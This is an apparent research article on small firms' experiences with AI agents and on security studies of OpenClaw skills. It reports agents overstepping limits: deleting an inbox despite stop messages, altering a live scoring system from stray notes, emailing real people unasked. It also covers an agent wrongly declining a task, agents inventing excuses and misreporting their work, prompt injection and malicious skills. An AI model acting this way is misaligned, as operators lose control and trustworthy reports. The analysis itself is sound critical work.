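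The ban was in the agent's memory and in its rules, but no software enforced it. When Lemkin and Lerutte asked what had happened, 10K replied that it had forgotten to read the memory, and that it should have passed an irreversible action to a person first. The claim about memory is plausible, since stored rules don't always reach the model, but it is another explanation written after the event. The claim about passing the action to a person is puzzling because, by SaaStr's account, the agent did ask for approval. Perhaps they approved the list and the message without seeing the sending address, which would be easy to miss on a phone in a car.

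SaaStr concluded that irreversible actions need a safeguard that works even when the agent doesn't remember the rule. An email service that rejected the banned address would have blocked this message. The click required before the newsletter goes out might not have helped, because this message was sent by a different route.

They had also asked Annie, the conference agent, to find every investor, founder and chief executive attending and invite them to the brunch. Annie had access to all the attendee data, but it declined, saying that it could see only 17 investors and chief executives and that somebody would have to upload a spreadsheet. An hour earlier it had written what Lemkin considered an excellent email.

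An agent relies on its context window to determine what data it has, so if a search looks in the wrong place or matches too few job titles, the agent may treat the incomplete result as complete. SaaStr hasn't established which happened here. The mistake was easy to spot because 17 was absurdly low for an event with 10,000 people. An answer of 900 might have gone unquestioned, leaving hundreds of people without an invitation.

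### A missing session and a wrong invoice

A few weeks earlier, another fault had removed Lerutte from her own conference's list of highlights. SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 002* (2026), released on April 22, opens with the story. The agent that maintained the agenda fetched sessions from Bizzabo, the firm's event software, ranked them and published the top ten. After SaaStr added 20 speakers, the agent stopped at 50 sessions and missed the rest, including Lerutte's, which belonged in the top five by attendee interest.

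When staff asked about the gap, the agent first blamed the connection with Bizzabo, then suggested that they must have told it to filter for certain titles. SaaStr reports that neither explanation was true. When staff pressed it, the agent replied that it had no clear record of what had removed the session and should have said so "instead of constructing a theory".

Lemkin calls this laziness and thinks that agents do just enough to finish a task. A more ordinary explanation is that software usually delivers long lists in pages, and a program that stops after 50 items works correctly until there are 51. Either way, the output showed no sign of the failure, because a list of ten sessions looks the same whether it came from 50 candidates or 70. Lerutte noticed because the missing session was hers, much as Corzan at LAUNCH caught an error because he knew his own guest list. Another failure at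 SaaStr lasted longer. A bug stopped one agent from taking in new data, but the agent kept producing normal-looking work, and the staff investigated only when the results felt slightly off.

10K handled its first three deals under supervision and the fourth alone, and it has since produced one incorrect invoice. This is the least informative of the failures because its cause and the agent's error rate are unknown. SaaStr hasn't said what was wrong with the invoice or how many correct ones the agent sent. Three supervised deals were too few to show whether the agent was reliable, since an agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong has a 73 percent chance of getting three in a row right.

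### Changes that nobody requested

The next two failures came in the same week, around the middle of 2026, and both involved Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Lerutte had switched Replit to a more powerful setting, which used Fable, to move the firm's marketing data to a new system. During that work, the model also added a check to the contract process. The check skipped any document that might be a confidentiality agreement or otherwise not binding.

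An agent at SaaStr skipped a signed contract because its title didn't contain the name of the conference, although the items listed inside did. Lemkin found out when the deal closed and he didn't get the usual email. Many companies would want such a check, but SaaStr didn't need one because everything its customers sign through PandaDoc, its contract software, is a sales contract. When Lerutte asked for evidence that the firm had many other kinds of contract, the agent answered that it had never seen one. SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte* covers both stories at length.

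The check caused harm by relying on a title as a guide to the contents and by skipping doubtful contracts without alerting anyone. An alert about the one contract would have taken Lemkin a minute to handle, but without it nobody knew that no invoice had gone out.

In the other case, Lemkin had connected Claude to his Google Drive because he couldn't upload a document any other way. That didn't work, and he forgot to disconnect it. He and Lerutte had separately turned on a trial connection that let Claude make changes in Replit. With both connections active, Fable read a document called "Jason's Gems", in which Lemkin had jotted loose ideas for a service that matches chief executives with sales leaders. It then changed the service's live scoring system to fit the notes.

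Lemkin discovered this only because a message in Replit mentioned a conflict with the document's name. He asked Claude for a record of the session, and it reported none, so his account is partly a reconstruction. He didn't think the changes were foolish and may eventually want some of them. He disconnected both links that day and went back to copying text between the two programs by hand.

This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, since the model treated the operator's own notes as an order. But the agent would have had the same powers if someone else had written the text, so a stranger who could get a file into that Drive, perhaps by sharing one with Lemkin, might also have been able to alter the scoring. The problem required both connections, because Google Drive supplied the text and the link to Replit let the model act on it.

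Lemkin calls this kind of failure "model aggression" and distinguishes it from drift, a gradual decline such as when instructions that used to work produce worse results after a model update. In aggression, an agent does more than the operator asked because the model has concluded the extra step is right. He considers aggression harder to detect because each change looks reasonable when somebody finally finds it.

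The distinction between drift and aggression helps operators decide what to check. They can look for drift by giving an agent the same test every week and comparing the scores. Unrequested changes may not affect those scores, so finding them requires a record of everything the agent altered. But the two terms don't cover most of SaaStr's failures. The agenda agent did too little, Annie did nothing, and 10K broke a rule while carrying out a request. "Aggression" also suggests a temperament, but SaaStr observed only two changes it hadn't ordered. The deletion of 2025 fits that description equally well.

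### Checking the work

Lemkin names three problems that recur across the agents. One is that checking now takes longer than building. One day he spent 11 hours on new features, and he could go only as fast as he could check each fix. In a single session, the agent reported incorrectly on its own work four times. He recommends a separate program that scores the output after every change, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

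The second problem is that agents fix a fault only where somebody points to it. SaaStr had five copies of a rule about whom not to email, and its system for ranking customers depended on about 25 separate comparisons scattered through the code. An agent told to correct one of these would correct only that one. Lemkin now tries to ask where else a rule applies before requesting a change.

People can cause similar trouble by adding rules one at a time. SaaStr offers a free program that grades start-ups' pitch decks, and whenever it misread one, Lemkin added another instruction. By the fourteenth instruction, the program treated almost any deck that gave both current sales and a forecast as too ambiguous to read. It stored a zero for the missing figure, which lowered the other scores. During the conference in May, it gave an F to 53 percent of the 216 decks it managed to grade. Lemkin first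 assumed that founders were uploading bad decks.

The third problem is that staff discover changes by accident. 10K told them that it was dropping an image-making service called Reve. Lemkin writes that it gave no such notice when it ended a seven-year Notion subscription, and that SaaStr found out from Notion's "you haven't logged in" email. In Episode 12, however, Lerutte reads that email, agrees with it and decides to cancel. If that version is right, the agent had made Notion unnecessary, but a person ended the subscription, and Lemkin's account attributes that person's decision to the agent. The discrepancy is small, but other stories that only SaaStr can vouch for may have changed in the same way.

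Having several agents with overlapping jobs makes checking harder. Lerutte rebuilt 10K on a rival service, Lovable, with the same written specification and data. The Replit version proposed three marketing ideas a day and favoured email, while the Lovable version proposed four and favoured paid advertising and an immediate flash sale. An agent's output depends on the service's own instructions and the underlying model as well as the written specification. When two agents disagree, the operator still has to work out which is right, and Lemkin finds this harder than reconciling two spreadsheets because both agents sound confident.

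This was SaaStr's main reason for cutting the number of agents, and it also influenced the finance work. Lerutte had planned a separate finance agent with tighter limits, but built the functions into 10K because it already had the sales data. That removed one possible source of conflicting answers, but it also means the agent that used the banned address now sends the invoices.

### Staff time and cost

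SaaStr's estimates of the time that agents require have risen steeply.

| Period | Agents | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3 | 30 minutes a day for Lemkin and Lerutte together |
| October 2025 | 20, about 12 of them central | One hour a day for Lerutte |
| Early 2026 | More than 20 | 30 percent of Lerutte's time |
| Mid-2026 | More than 20 | Eight hours a day each for Lemkin and Lerutte |

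The last figure includes much more than supervision. On the Tuesday that Lerutte describes, she spent about an hour checking the daily figures, the payment queue and whether the automatic jobs were running. She spent the other seven hours on work that started with redirecting a few web forms. The agent correctly pointed out that the pages around the forms were poor and offered to rebuild them. It then suggested turning a 60-page sales document into a personalised website that would show what each sponsor had read. The suggestions were good enough to accept, so a one-hour job took the whole day.

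SaaStr's rules of thumb are less helpful because they differ widely. In one article, SaaStr recommends half a full-time person for each agent, or ten people for 20 agents, but puts the upkeep of 10K and QBee together at three to five hours a week. In its podcast notes, SaaStr estimates that managing 20 agents properly would take 6.7 hours a day, which it calls "impossible".

SaaStr says its whole operation costs more than $500,000 a year, including tools, platforms and management time, but the separate costs it reports don't fit that total. In March 2026 Replit charged $254.06 for 10K and QBee, and $2,324 for all of SaaStr's apps and agents there, or about $28,000 a year at that rate. The same article puts the bought agents at $25,000 or more a month each and names five, which together would cost at least $1.5 million a year. Yet SaaStr says elsewhere that Artisan, one of the five, costs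 in the low thousands a month. It is fairly clear that the home-made agents are cheap to run, but not what the rest cost.

The three people also get help from suppliers' engineers, who aren't included in the headcount. These engineers have set up agents for SaaStr, and one used to update an agent's settings before anyone asked. When that engineer went on leave, the replacement couldn't solve a problem, and Lemkin had to go to the supplier's chief executive. One of SaaStr's suppliers has said it will stop providing such engineers to customers with fewer than 5,000 employees. An ordinary small firm could expect less attention than SaaStr, a well-known publisher that reviews software in public.

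### What the agents gained

Some of the benefits are specific enough to be credible. After SaaStr connected 10K to its accounts, the agent found two customers still paying $300 a month each for a product the firm had stopped supporting six years earlier. Together they would have paid about $43,000 over that time. The agent also pointed out that the firm's billing service could send payment reminders automatically, a setting SaaStr had overlooked for eight years. Before the conference, QBee sent 83 sponsors personal lists of their unfinished tasks at 12:23 a.m., and SaaStr says there were fewer questions the next day.

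The sales figures are harder to interpret. SaaStr credits its agents with more than $2.4 million in closed sales, but it counts any sale where an agent had contact with the customer before the purchase. An agent that greets every visitor to a website will have contact with many people who would have bought anyway. Most accounts put the number of meetings Amelia AI booked before the conference at 614, but SaaStr gives 682 in one article.

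Lemkin most often cites revenue, which went from falling 19 percent a year to growing 47 percent. If those were consecutive years, revenue of $100 would have fallen to $81 and then risen to $119, so about half of the later growth made up for the earlier loss. The market had also changed. In October 2025 SaaStr described budgets for AI products as exploding and said that for companies selling them "everything works", including events. The following May, SaaStr's *Tragedy Apps, Database Deletions, AI PR Pitches I Block on Sight* (2026) called its sponsors "fully AI-native" and reported attendance at more than 140 percent of the previous year's. A conference about AI might have grown strongly that year even with human salespeople.

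SaaStr cut ticket prices by 15 percent on 10K's advice and credits the cut with about 40 percent more attendance. Some of the additional attendees would presumably have come at the old price. Without a similar conference that grew without agents, or an earlier year with the same demand, readers can't separate the agents' contribution from the effect of booming interest in the conference's subject.

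The company also earns money from interest in agents, by selling tickets to events where people learn to build them and sponsorships to companies that make them. SaaStr Fund has invested in Gorgias, which sells automated customer support. SaaStr uses HappyFox's support agent and has carried HappyFox advertising on its podcast. Qualified's chief executive conducted Lemkin and Lerutte's long interview of October 2025 in Qualified's studio. The reports of failures are more credible than the reports of gains because they embarrass both SaaStr and its suppliers, but dramatic failures also attract viewers to a show about agents.

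Salesforce, which has since bought Qualified, also uses SaaStr to promote its products. Salesforce's *SaaStr events run on agentic support* presents the firm as a success. In a summary of a conference panel, Salesforce states that all 25 of SaaStr's agents run on Agentforce. But SaaStr says that Agentforce does one job there and that 10K, Annie and QBee run on Replit.

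## Shorter accounts from other operators, including agents that ignored instructions

LAUNCH and SaaStr both broadcast their experiments with agents and have founders who invest in software companies, so their experience may not be typical. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had less at stake, although he discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. He tried OpenClaw in late January 2026 and removed it within about a week.

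### A briefing that worked 70 percent of the time

Newton installed the program, then still called Clawdbot, on his own MacBook Pro. In about ten minutes he had connected an email account, his calendar and several of his note and task apps. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, he calls the simple installation the high point of his time with it.

Casey Newton used an AI agent to build a morning briefing. He wanted to type "good morning" and receive the weather, the emails he should answer, his appointments and his overdue tasks. He also asked for wrestling broadcasts, new episodes of *RuPaul's Drag Race* and the week's new films. In *Tech Grapples With ICE + Casey Tries Clawdbot* (2026), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he presents with Kevin Roose, he said the briefing worked about 70 percent of the time after several days of adjustments. It failed again when he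 tried to show it to Roose during the recording. Newton said that something broke every day he used the agent, and that he had no idea what was going wrong inside it.

An agent can have a 70 percent success rate even if each part of its task usually works. The briefing had about seven parts. If each worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work on 70 percent of mornings, and Newton would have seen about two broken briefings a week.

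The briefing disappointed Newton even when it worked. He said connecting services had felt productive, but a day later he saw he had built a complicated widget that told him the weather. He did like the memory files, which helped the agent find a tool it had built the day before. By Thursday he had published his column about uninstalling the agent. A few days later, in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he called the promise of an agent working around the clock "a mirage" and said the software was unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise.

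### The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue's agent did far more than she had allowed, whereas Newton's mostly failed to do things. Yue is the director of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had used OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

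The agent began deleting mail. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot, in which the agent keeps running commands while she writes to it. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". A comment in one of the agent's commands described a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue ran to her Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there.

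TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent afterwards acknowledged trashing and archiving "hundreds of emails". Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the executive may have been able to recover them.

Yue called it a rookie mistake. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a reply in which she wrote that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

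### How a summary can remove an instruction

A hypothetical example shows why the small trial couldn't reveal the problem. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each email adds 400. A test inbox of 100 emails adds 40,000 tokens, so the whole session fits, and the model receives the user's instruction word for word on every pass. An inbox of 5,000 emails adds two million tokens, ten times what the window can hold.

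After nearly 500 emails the context window is almost full, and the framework has a model summarise the older part of the conversation. The instruction is at the very beginning of that part and takes up perhaps 25 tokens; almost everything else is mail. A summary meant to let the work continue will probably record the task, the progress so far and the messages to keep. It may leave out the condition about waiting, or weaken it, for example to a remark that the user is interested in suggestions.

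The framework then replaces the original messages with the summary. On the next pass, the model receives an unfinished clean-up job, a tool that deletes mail and no rule against using it, so deleting mail is a reasonable next step. The next summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out once doesn't come back. Even a fairly reliable process is risky over a long job. If each summary had a 95 percent chance of preserving the rule, the rule would survive ten summaries only about 60 percent of the time.

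The hardware site 3DTested notes that text in OpenClaw's main memory file survives compaction, and that Yue's agent afterwards edited the file itself. The Daily Star reports that the agent added a new rule there. Saving a rule to memory may not ensure that an agent follows it, since SaaStr's agent used a banned email address despite a rule in its memory.

Compaction also doesn't fully explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. *Context Window Compaction and Agent Safety*, a technical note on a personal website, suggests that compaction can also make an agent lose or downgrade stop commands. A simpler explanation may be that OpenClaw didn't recognize her messages as stop commands. According to 3DTested, it has a built-in response to the plain word "stop", but none of the four messages in Yue's screenshot consisted of that word alone. If the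 software required an exact match, it would have passed her messages to the model as ordinary conversation, and the model might not have interpreted them until it had finished what it was doing.

### Messages sent without approval

Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI* and runs the software start-up ChatPRD, was more careful than Newton when she tried the program, which was then still called Clawdbot. She put it in a separate user account on an old MacBook Air, with its own email address and a limited set of passwords. When it requested broad access to her Google account, she let it only view her calendar, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *I gave Clawdbot (aka Moltbot) full access to my computer*.

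Vo then asked the agent to email some podcast guests about rescheduling. She hadn't asked to see a draft, and the agent sent the emails immediately. It also wrote them as Vo, even though she had given it its own identity. Later it entered all the family's events in the calendar on the wrong day. Her best result came from a research task, in which the agent read what people on Reddit thought of her product and produced a well-organised report with links.

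Lenny's Newsletter concludes that agents need more precise instructions than chatbots. That is true, but a busy person would have to remember to write "draft" every time. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would have caught the omission.

Rob Leclerc, a partner at AgFunder, had a similar surprise involving far more recipients. AgFunder is a venture firm that invests in food and farming and owns a news site, AgFunderNews. Leclerc built an automated newsroom called type0 on a single desktop computer in his office. Its agents found stories, wrote them and checked one another's work, making 60 to 100 model calls per article. To get original quotes, he gave the reporter agents a tool for requesting comments and tested it by suggesting that one of them interview him.

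In *How AgFunder is using AI to build a venture firm that remembers*, Leclerc reports that one of his agents emailed him. Half an hour later it had signed itself up for a voice-calling service and telephoned him. By morning the agents had contacted about a hundred real people, some of whom had replied, and he unplugged the machine.

Unlike Yue's agent, these agents broke no rule that their operators mention. Leclerc had tested the tool on one person, but apparently nothing in the software restricted it to that person, and its purpose was to ask sources for comment. The phone call is stranger, because the agent acquired a means of communication that its operator hadn't given it. An operator who lists an agent's tools may therefore underestimate what it can do if it can open new accounts through a web browser.

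### Agents as colleagues

Every, a media company that also sells software, gave each of its 25 full-time employees an OpenClaw agent in the company's Slack. Its chief executive, Shipper, posted that the company used them for "all of our work". His colleagues had stopped asking him about Proof, a document editor he had built, because they knew his agent, R2-C2, could answer.

In May 2026 two of his executives were less enthusiastic. *We Gave Every Employee an AI Agent* (Gell and Williams, 2026) reports that within a few weeks the agents had brought "more frustration than efficiency". The agents often said they weren't connected to email or Notion when they were. Some answered requests with "Terminated" or a yawning emoji. One gave an unsolicited opinion of a competitor's marketing after months of silence.

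Gell and Williams trace part of the trouble to OpenClaw's frequent updates, which fixed some faults and introduced others. The larger problem was that employees had to repair their own agents, which suited people who like tinkering but annoyed everyone else. Some agents were exceptions, including R2-C2, which managed bug reports for Proof, and one that helped a staff writer work faster.

Every kept using agents but decided to replace personal ones with shared ones that have defined jobs, so that one person can make an improvement for everyone instead of ten people each making it themselves. Every had earlier described the personal bond between employee and agent on its podcast as one of the best things about the arrangement. The company had a commercial interest in both views, since it offered its agents to customers under the name Plus One, and the May article ends by inviting readers to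 join the waiting list for version 2.0. It had little reason to invent faults in its own product, but it did have a reason to blame them on a design it was about to replace.

The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American that he founded a company, HurumoAI, in which every other co-founder and employee is an agent. One of them, Kyle Law, claimed to have attended Stanford University, which the notes to Ratliff's interview on the podcast Practical AI list as part of an invented life story. The company also advertised for an intern on LinkedIn. More than 300 people applied, and they might have believed Law's claim. If an agent saves such a claim in a memory file, later sessions will load it as a fact. Ratliff was making a podcast about the company, so he had a reason to let the agents run longer than a firm with customers would.

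Venture firms have published more positive accounts. In March 2026, Union Square Ventures (USV), a New York firm, described its first three months of building agents. One agent turns meeting transcripts into notes on companies and people, another logs pitches from the firm's group email, and a third keeps memos on possible deals. They have wide access, including to calendars, financing documents and meeting transcripts. USV (2026) recommends giving agents the same information and tools as an employee, contrary to Rahul Sood's warning to LAUNCH. Like Sood, it advises starting with a single problem.

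USV admits that a few of its early experiments were attractive demonstrations that solved nothing. The deal agent also once made a couple of errors in an email about a company, and staff corrected it in the same thread. USV doesn't say whether the correction lasted. In a separate announcement that it had co-led a $20 million financing of Tasklet, the company whose software runs the agents, USV writes that agents have roughly doubled the size of its team. That figure counts agents as team members and doesn't measure what they produce.

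The first agents at Social Leverage, another small venture firm, also dealt with meetings. Berk (2026) writes in *How We Actually Use AI at Social Leverage* that most of the firm's information used to be in people's memories or in incomplete notes, and that agents now let the team match the output of a much larger one. Like USV, he has difficulty proving this, since nobody knows what the larger team would have produced.

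After the newsroom experiment, AgFunder's Leclerc turned to GAIA Brain, an agent with access to a decade of the firm's articles, calls and deal memos. He says it already prepares meetings, summarises calls and finds old conversations. But it also misses records, picks the wrong tools, stops too early and gives correct answers without the context people need to trust them. He says fixing these failures is most of the work. Leclerc is writing partly for investors in his fund, which may give him a reason to play down the failures.

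Andy Triedman of Theory Ventures made a related argument in October 2026. His firm manages $688 million and uses agents to map markets, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. *For AI Agent Fleets, the Model Is Rarely the Bottleneck* (Bronsdon, 2026) summarises his view that context limits most agent work more than intelligence does. That fits several of the cases above. Every's agents, for example, needed accurate information about their own connections to use Notion, not more intelligence. Triedman's firm has invested in the database companies MotherDuck and LanceDB, so it would benefit if customers agreed with him. His argument also doesn't explain Vo's emails very well, because a competent assistant with the same information might have asked before sending them.

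### A week's bill

Artem Daniliants, an agency owner, spent about €2,000 on OpenClaw in a week in early 2026. He ran it on a rented server and gave it read-only access to Gmail. Within three minutes it was forwarding urgent emails to his phone. It then found 20 Nordic software companies and drafted a personal sales email to each in ten minutes. It asked him to review the drafts before it queued them. He thought they were better than what most junior salespeople write.

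*AI agents are slot machines* is one operator's account of using OpenClaw. His daily spending began at €20 to €30, rose to €100 and then €300, and reached nearly €1,000 on the worst day. He blames the way OpenClaw repeats and corrects its own work, since each repetition uses more tokens. He also blames himself, writing that about half of what he did that week was pulling a lever to see what would come up. He reports that every update broke something and that the same request could produce a different format each time.

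He moved most of the work to Claude Code, where he approves a plan before the agent begins and pays a fixed €200 a month. His one week with OpenClaw cost as much as ten months of Claude Code. He says he is slower now but the quality is much higher.

A researcher at the AI company Hugging Face spent more than $400 on Claude alone in one week but stayed enthusiastic. He ran the agent on a separate small computer, and it sent him a briefing every morning and reminded him about work twice a week. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes his plan to use a cheaper model by default and send simple tasks to a model on his own machine. The $400 paid for experimenting, which was close to his job but which a podcast producer wouldn't need.

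Vo also kept using agents, and by the end of March she had nine running on several Mac minis and old laptops, according to Lenny's Podcast's *From skeptic to true believer*. They handled sales enquiries, podcast preparation, a course and her family's schedule. She said the value was so high that she was "willing to go through the pain". In this account, her first attempt took eight hours to set up and deleted the family calendar. The earlier summary mentions only events on the wrong day, so either there was a second accident or the story had become exaggerated.

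### Kinds of failure, and who reports them

The failures in these accounts fall into five groups, and operators discovered them in different ways.

| Failure | Example | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten rule | Yue's agent deleted mail without her agreement | She saw its commands on her phone |
| Invented or unchecked fact | Every's agents denied having connections that they had | Staff knew about the connections |
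| Silent failure | Vo's agent put family events on the wrong day | She noticed the dates |
| Unrequested action | AgFunder's agents contacted about 100 people | Replies arrived |
| Cost | Daniliants spent about €2,000 in a week | He looked at the billing page |

LAUNCH and SaaStr reported all of these problems except a runaway bill, and LAUNCH came close to that with its $300 days, so the two long accounts don't look like outliers. But they contain many more silent failures, such as missing rows, than the short ones, probably because their staff used the agents for longer and knew the guest lists and conference agendas by heart. Someone who tries an agent for a week may never notice a failure of this kind, though they will notice a deleted inbox.

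Published stories are also a poor guide to how often anything happens. Suppose 10,000 people try an agent. A hundred have a disaster, a hundred have a triumph, and the other 9,800 find it mildly useful or lose interest. If half of the people with a dramatic story publish it, and 1 percent of the others publish theirs, readers will find 100 dramatic accounts and 98 ordinary ones, even though only 2 percent of users had a dramatic experience.

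Repeated coverage adds to the distortion. Fortune (2026), Windows Central, Dataconomy and many other outlets reported the incident with Yue's inbox, and a reader who sees the story several times could easily mistake it for several incidents. The incident made the news because of her job. If an accountant had lost 200 emails the same way, the press probably wouldn't have covered it.

Ordinary successes get even less attention. USV's office manager built an agent that reads the team's calendars at five each morning and registers the day's visitors with the building's front desk. The agent gets one paragraph in a long article about more ambitious agents.

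None of these operators describes losing confidential data to an attacker. It may not have happened to them, but it could also have gone unreported. A venture firm whose agent had leaked a founder's pitch deck would have good reason to keep quiet, and it might not have noticed the leak.

Most of the accounts also date from the first five months of 2026. Newton said in January that software that barely worked then might be quite good by November. AgFunder and Theory were still using agents in the second half of the year, but neither has published a before-and-after comparison that would show whether he was right.

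## What forum posts, bug reports and software scans show across many installations

Researchers have looked beyond operators' own stories by collecting forum posts and bug reports, scanning the skills in public marketplaces, and searching the internet for copies of OpenClaw that strangers can reach. Each method covers hundreds or thousands of cases, but none shows how many firms agents have harmed.

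### What users and developers report

In October 2026, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin of York University in Toronto published *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* a study of OpenClaw's security problems as its users and developers describe them. They started with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July. Two language models sorted the posts independently, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both models marked as possibly about security. People then read these and kept 162, which had 1,787 comments. The researchers also took 358 issues labelled as security from OpenClaw's page on GitHub, where developers track bugs, and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem.

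Two people compared each report with a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled their disagreements. One report could contain several weaknesses. The researchers counted 521 in total and grouped them into eight categories.

| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | The agent uses an account without permission |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats or keys show up in logs or replies |
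| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | The agent may obey text in an email or web page |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill runs harmful code with the agent's permissions |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords sit in plain text files |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Strangers can reach the agent from the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Repeated retries use up tokens |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | The agent leaves no record of what it did |

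Access problems were twice as common as the whole injection category, although prompt injection gets the most attention in discussions of agent security. That fits the operators' accounts, in which agents mostly did damage with access somebody had given them. But the labels only classify what people wrote, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each weakness.

Users on Reddit and developers on GitHub describe different parts of the problem. A Reddit post tends to cover a whole set-up and describes about two weaknesses on average, while a GitHub issue usually reports one. Reddit users worry that a hostile email or web page could take over their agent. GitHub issues are more likely to identify a particular piece of code that doesn't check its input.

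Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggested remedies in the Reddit comments. The most common was limiting what the agent can access (27 percent), followed by running it in an isolated environment (17 percent), monitoring it (14 percent) and being cautious about skills written by other people (12 percent). Protecting passwords, requiring human approval and closing off network access each made up 10 percent. The study counted how often people recommended each remedy but didn't test whether any of them work.

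Many of the users' suggestions are habits that the owner has to keep up. One user tells the agent to ask for confirmation before it makes any changes. A developer on GitHub addressed the same concern by adding a screen that shows pending actions and requires approval. The screen is the stronger solution, since Summer Yue's agent had also been told to wait but acted anyway.

### Why 162 posts in 25,000 is not an accident rate

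The 25,000 are posts, not installations, and one owner may write 20 of them while another writes none. Dividing 162 by 25,000 gives less than 1 percent, but that is not the share of OpenClaw users who have a security problem.

Many of the 162 also express a fear instead of reporting an event. The study quotes complaints from seven posts to illustrate the weaknesses, and only two of the quotations describe something that happened to the writer. In one, an agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. In the other, an agent got stuck in a loop and used about two million tokens in six hours while its owner slept. Another post warns about hundreds of other people's installations, citing "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways".

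The count of posts leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Suppose 1,000 owners had a security failure, 100 of them noticed and 50 wrote about it. With 112 posts from people who were only worried, the total would be 162. It would also be 162 if only 50 owners had a failure and all of them posted about it. The count is therefore compatible with 50 failures, 1,000 or many more.

The sorting may also have missed some relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no mistakes. But if 1 percent of the rejected posts were relevant, there would still be a 13 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 200, and the study would have missed about 240 relevant posts, more than it kept. The researchers therefore call their counts lower bounds.

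Bug counts have a similar weakness, because they depend on how hard people look. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories, or notices of a security fault, between January 31 and April 15. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and the pace then rose as more researchers joined in. An unaudited program would have a shorter list and might be less safe. Only 28 of the advisories concerned the distribution of skills and other add-ons, which other researchers have studied by scanning the marketplaces.

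### Where the 26 percent figure comes from

In January, Rahul Sood credited Cisco with the finding that 26 percent of skills had vulnerabilities, but the figure appears to come from another group. Liu, Wang and colleagues published the same percentage that month in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), and none of them lists Cisco as an employer.

The study started with 42,447 skills collected in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After duplicates, very short skills and non-English ones were removed, 31,132 remained. Neither marketplace was ClawHub, so the result doesn't describe OpenClaw's own registry. This is easy to miss in later works such as *SkillProbe* (2026), which cites the figure immediately after introducing ClawHub.

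The scan used one program to search each skill for risky patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address, and another to look for suspicious instructions. If either found something, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the skill and judged whether the risk was real. The scan found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1 percent of those scanned.

About half of these skills had only minor faults. A typical fault was relying on other software without specifying the version, which could let in a harmful update unnoticed. Another 8.1 percent of all the skills had patterns that could be either careless or hostile, such as sending data to a fixed address. The remaining 5.2 percent had what the researchers considered strong signs of malice, such as deliberately unreadable code.

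A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended, while a malicious skill's author means to harm the user. The scan couldn't reliably tell them apart, and Liu, Wang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the 26 percent as a count of malicious skills. They reviewed 87 of the riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of bad intent in 23.

In a test on 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled, the scanner caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged eight others, four of them legitimate security tools. So it was fairly good at finding risky patterns, but this test didn't measure whether it could recognise intent.

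Several of the same researchers then looked specifically for malicious skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January. Their software flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and they ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 did something alarming, such as contacting an undocumented address. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills collected.

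If 5.2 percent of the skills had been malicious, as the strongest warning signs in the earlier study seemed to suggest, there would have been about 5,100 malicious skills. The count of 157 is a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and a skill could wait longer before doing harm. But the bait test is very unlikely to have missed more than 95 percent of the malicious skills.

A figure from the security company Snyk has also been misreported. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub in early February. They found security issues in 1,467 (36.8 percent), prompt injection in 2.6 percent, and 76 skills they could confirm as malicious. Snyk sells security scanning, and the title of its blog post exaggerated the need for it: "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads".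 By the end of March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) had repeated the error, describing a prompt injection risk in 36 percent of all skills.

### Malicious skills in circulation

Confirmed cases are much rarer than flagged ones, but there are hundreds of them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 150,000 skills from seven registries. The researchers checked everything their software flagged and found that about two thirds of it was malicious.

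| Study | Skills examined | Flagged by software | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 | 23, from 87 reviewed |
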